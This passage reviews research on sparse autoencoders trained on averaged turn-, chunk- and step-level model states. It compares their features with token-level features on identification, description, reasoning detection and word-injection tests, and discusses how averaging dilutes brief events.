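A token-level SAE also handles averages badly, since it had none in its training data. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured the error in the rebuilt state as a share of the state's squared size. Their token-level SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. An SAE they trained on averages had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from rebuilding every state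 as zero.

So anyone who wants to average first needs an SAE trained on averaged states. This may partly explain why Karne got erratic results from them. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a small SAE with 256 features, trained on averaged states from reasoning prompts. Such an SAE learns its own features, so its results can't be read as a different summary of the token-level results.

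### The wrong-answer puzzle

Der and colleagues measured features over whole turns, where a turn is a single message from the user or the assistant. They took about 1.58 million assistant messages from a public collection of chats, averaged the layer 19 states of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct over each message, and trained an SAE with 32,768 features to reconstruct the averages. For comparison, they trained a token-level SAE of the same size on the same messages.

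The messages average about 170 tokens. Both SAEs use roughly 128 features at a time, so the token-level SAE produces over 21,000 activations for a typical message and the turn-level SAE produces about 128.

They expect different features because details of individual tokens change constantly and tend to cancel out in an average, while subject, tone and behaviour persist. They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes the fast changes in a signal and keeps the slow ones.

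In the paper's main example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The most active token-level features had labels about digits and numerical reasoning, and none of those labels mentioned a mistake. Two of the turn-level features were labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts".

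Der and colleagues picked this example by hand from 316,000 messages because the contrast was striking. The label may also be overstated. Both examples they publish for the puzzle feature are wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle. If chatbots in this collection nearly always fail such puzzles, a feature for the puzzle would have the same top examples as a feature for the wrong answer. Replacing 95 with 88 would distinguish these two possibilities, but Der and colleagues don't report trying it. The evidence for the other feature is a little better, since its examples include a different kind of false claim, that 119 is the largest prime below 100.

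### Why the better description is the worse identifier

Der and colleagues then ran tests on 2,000 messages, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the identification test, the judge received the labels of a message's most active features and had to pick that message out of ten. In the description test, it compared two lists of labels and chose the one that described the message more completely. The researchers also had the judge rank all the lists at once, and they used text embeddings to measure how close the labels were to a summary of the message.

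| Features | Right message out of ten | Share of comparisons won | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |

The comparisons in the third column include two lists from a hybrid SAE, which did badly and so raised the other lists' shares. In direct comparisons, the turn-level features beat the token-level maximum 79.7% of the time. The same researchers' short account in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a newsletter from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives 77%, which is probably the result against the sum.

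The results conflict because the tests reward different things. A judge can identify a message from one unusual detail. If a label mentions neurotoxins and only one of the ten texts does, the judge can ignore the other 127 labels. Ranking features by their maximum activation suits this task because it puts features that respond strongly to a rare word at the top of the list.

Such a detail counts for little in the description test, which compares labels with summaries that have 24 fields, including subject, tone, intended audience and degree of certainty. Claude wrote the summaries under instructions not to quote or paraphrase the message. A label about neurotoxins fits one or two of those fields, while a label about enthusiastic technical explanations fits several.

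A list can therefore win the description test with labels broad enough to fit thousands of other messages. Such labels are useful to someone auditing long conversations, but winning the test with them isn't evidence that the features are more accurate.

The size of the preference is also uncertain. When Der and colleagues varied the judge, the turn-level features beat the token-level maximum between 68% and 84% of the time in three set-ups and 51% of the time in a fourth, in which they had written the start of the judge's answer. They consider the fourth set-up unreliable.

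Some of the preference may also be for the labels rather than the features. The labelling model received whole messages with one value each for turn-level features, but messages with the most active tokens marked for token-level features, so it was bound to write more about words in the second case.

Token-level SAEs can also have features for broad behaviour. Der and colleagues prompted the model to act out various traits and looked for features that were much more active when it did. For an evil persona, the leading token-level feature had the label "Jailbroken AI personas providing harmful, dangerous instructional content". The leading turn-level feature was about insulting and dismissive speech, which is no closer to the trait.

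### Other ways to look beyond one token

Several groups have changed what an SAE encodes, what it has to reproduce, or both. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works with single steps in a problem's solution. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) keep the token as the unit but use its neighbours in training, and both call the result a temporal SAE.

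| SAE | What it encodes | What training asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk (Wang) | Average state of a chunk | Rebuild the same average |
| Cross-Chunk (Wang) | Average state of a chunk | Predict the average of a neighbouring chunk |
| Joint-Chunk (Wang) | Average state of a chunk | Both of these |
| Step-level (Yang) | A reasoning step, read together with what came before | Rebuild the text of the step |
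| Temporal (Bhalla) | One token's state | Rebuild the state, with a fifth of the features staying similar on adjacent tokens |
| Temporal (Lubana) | One token's state and the states before it | Rebuild the state from a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new |

Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison with token-level SAEs, training every SAE on the same billion tokens and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, with 65,536 features each. A language model read ten strongly activating passages for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Averaging doubled the share of high-level features, from 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE to 34.8% in Mean-Chunk.

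Cross-Chunk was best at finding related text. The task was to take one passage and find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length, when the two passages had few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. However, Cross-Chunk is trained to predict one part of a document from another, so this test resembles its training task.

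The step-level SAE takes no average. It uses the state at the end of a step, after the encoder has read the step and everything before it. A decoder that also has the earlier text must then write out the step, so the features only need to carry what the step adds. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on all the features together to predict properties of a step:

| Features | Correct, easier problems (GSM8K) | Correct, harder problems (MATH-500) | Follows logically (MATH-500) | Error in predicted length (GSM8K) |
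|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 |
| Token-level, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 |
| Step-level, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 |
| Step-level, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 |

The step-level features were better at predicting whether a step follows logically, but on the harder problems they were no better than token-level features at predicting whether it is correct. Their largest advantage by far was in predicting the step's length. This makes sense, because features that have to reproduce a text must record its length and its beginning. Features for a whole step can therefore hold a lot of surface information. In one example, changing the features that different steps shared altered word choice and sentence structure. In another, swapping features unique to each step altered the order of the calculation.

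### Long spans favour topic and style

Training that rewards whatever stays the same across a passage will reward subject and style, because these change slowly. For example, Bhalla and colleagues trained one group of features to be similar on adjacent tokens and different between texts. On Gemma 2 2B, these features changed more smoothly than the matching group in an ordinary SAE (0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of sudden jumps, where lower is smoother). Scores for how well labels fit the features were the same, at 0.83.

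The "semantic" information that these features captured was the subject of an exam question, such as European history or medicine. In a smaller model, replacing the comparison between texts with a simple penalty on changes between adjacent tokens lowered accuracy at identifying the subject by seven percentage points, and accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by ten. Neither task requires following an argument.

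A smooth feature can also stay active for too long. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, and found that some features stayed active after the text they fitted had ended. In another experiment, they compared answers that human raters preferred with answers the raters rejected. Some of the features that differed between the two sets had labels about formal language, quotations and transition words. Bhalla and colleagues traced these differences to the greater length of the rejected answers.

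Comparing two sets of answers can turn up misleading features for whole turns too. When Der and colleagues instructed Qwen to make up facts, the turn-level feature that stood out most was labeled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite. When they instructed it to be flattering, the leading feature was for friendly farewells.

### Brief events get lost

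The wrong answer in Der and colleagues' puzzle came in a message of about 20 tokens, so dilution from averaging was not a serious problem. In a 1,000-token proof, a false step of 20 tokens would be only 2% of the tokens averaged, even if it made the whole proof invalid.

Wang and colleagues measured a drawback of this kind when they checked their reasoning experiment, which used the highest activation in each document. They kept the same token-level features but averaged the activations within 128-token chunks, took the highest average, and adjusted the detection cut-off to match. For the standard SAE's backtracking feature (backtracking is giving up one plan and trying another), detection fell by 31 percentage points. Correct rejections of texts that had the typical words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

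Averaging over whole passages seems to have hidden brief changes of plan as well as stray peaks on words like "wait", though the new cut-off may explain some of the difference.

Tokens with massive activations can have the opposite effect and dominate an average. A token whose state is 500 times larger than normal would outweigh the other 169 tokens in a message of 170. This could easily go unnoticed. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the states but missed a third of the variance outside one dominant direction. Der and colleagues used a version of the same model, but their messages probably had few such tokens, because their token-level SAE had an error of 16%, which should have been close to zero if one direction had dominated.

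Lubana and colleagues represent slow and fast information separately. They found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's state, and an ordinary SAE has to encode this predictable part again at every token. Their SAE separates it from what is new, so a brief event can show up in the new part without being diluted by an average. It reconstructs the states about as well as standard SAEs do.

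### Reasoning without its usual words

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether passage-level features depend on particular words. They used five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. A language model wrote 500 passages for each, and the researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature per kind from each SAE. They set the cut-offs so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would count as reasoning. For the remaining 100 passages, the language model wrote two new versions:

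- One keeps the reasoning but avoids the words that usually go with it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without "wait".
- The other keeps the words but has no such reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages in the versions without the usual words. The features from both token-level SAEs, including a temporal SAE like Bhalla and colleagues', detected under 5%.

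The test was harder for the token-level features because the words that the language model had to avoid or keep included the ones on which those features had peaked. Nobody looked up which words mattered most to the chunk-level features, so the new versions may have left those words in place. Wang and colleagues describe the test as anchored to the token-level baselines, and defend it by saying that people who search for reasoning don't want to miss passages that lack the obvious words. The 66% is good evidence that the Mean-Chunk feature doesn't need those particular words, but it could still depend on others.

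The combined score averages the share of reworded reasoning that a feature detects and the share of reasoning-free text that it correctly rejects, so a feature that never activated would score 50%. The standard token-level SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal one 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The chunk-level features therefore beat the 50% baseline but were far from reliable. The temporal SAE had been the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, so features that change smoothly can still depend heavily on vocabulary or subject.

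### Would passage-level features pass an injection test?

Ma and colleagues inserted three words into passages of 64 tokens. The same procedure would overstate how good passage-level features are. Suppose a feature has a value of 8 on the word "so" and 0 on every other token. Inserting the word three times raises the passage's average by 3 × 8 / 64 = 0.375. If reasoning text uses the word once every ten tokens, the feature's average there is 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, the feature would be active on reasoning text but inactive after the injection. Its maximum over tokens would be 8 in both cases, which would show that it responds to the word rather than to reasoning.

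A fairer test would insert the words as often as they occur in real reasoning. It would also need to include formatting, such as numbered steps, since one of Der and colleagues' turn-level features responds to outlines with Roman numerals. No published study appears to have done this for turn-, chunk- or step-level features.

Failing a test with reworded text isn't conclusive either. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, and found that features with convincing top examples can stop activating when a text is reworded without changing its meaning, especially if the features are rare and close to the cut-off. The turn-level and chunk-level SAEs apply a similar limit across a batch of texts, so a feature could fail because other features had larger activations rather than because it depended on the original words.

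Features from token-level SAEs can also respond to context. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) measures how much such features depend on the surrounding text. It examines 100 features that were more active on reasoning in the DeepSeek model that Ma and colleagues used. The features that depended more on context were harder to activate by inserting words and tended to stay active when the text was paraphrased.
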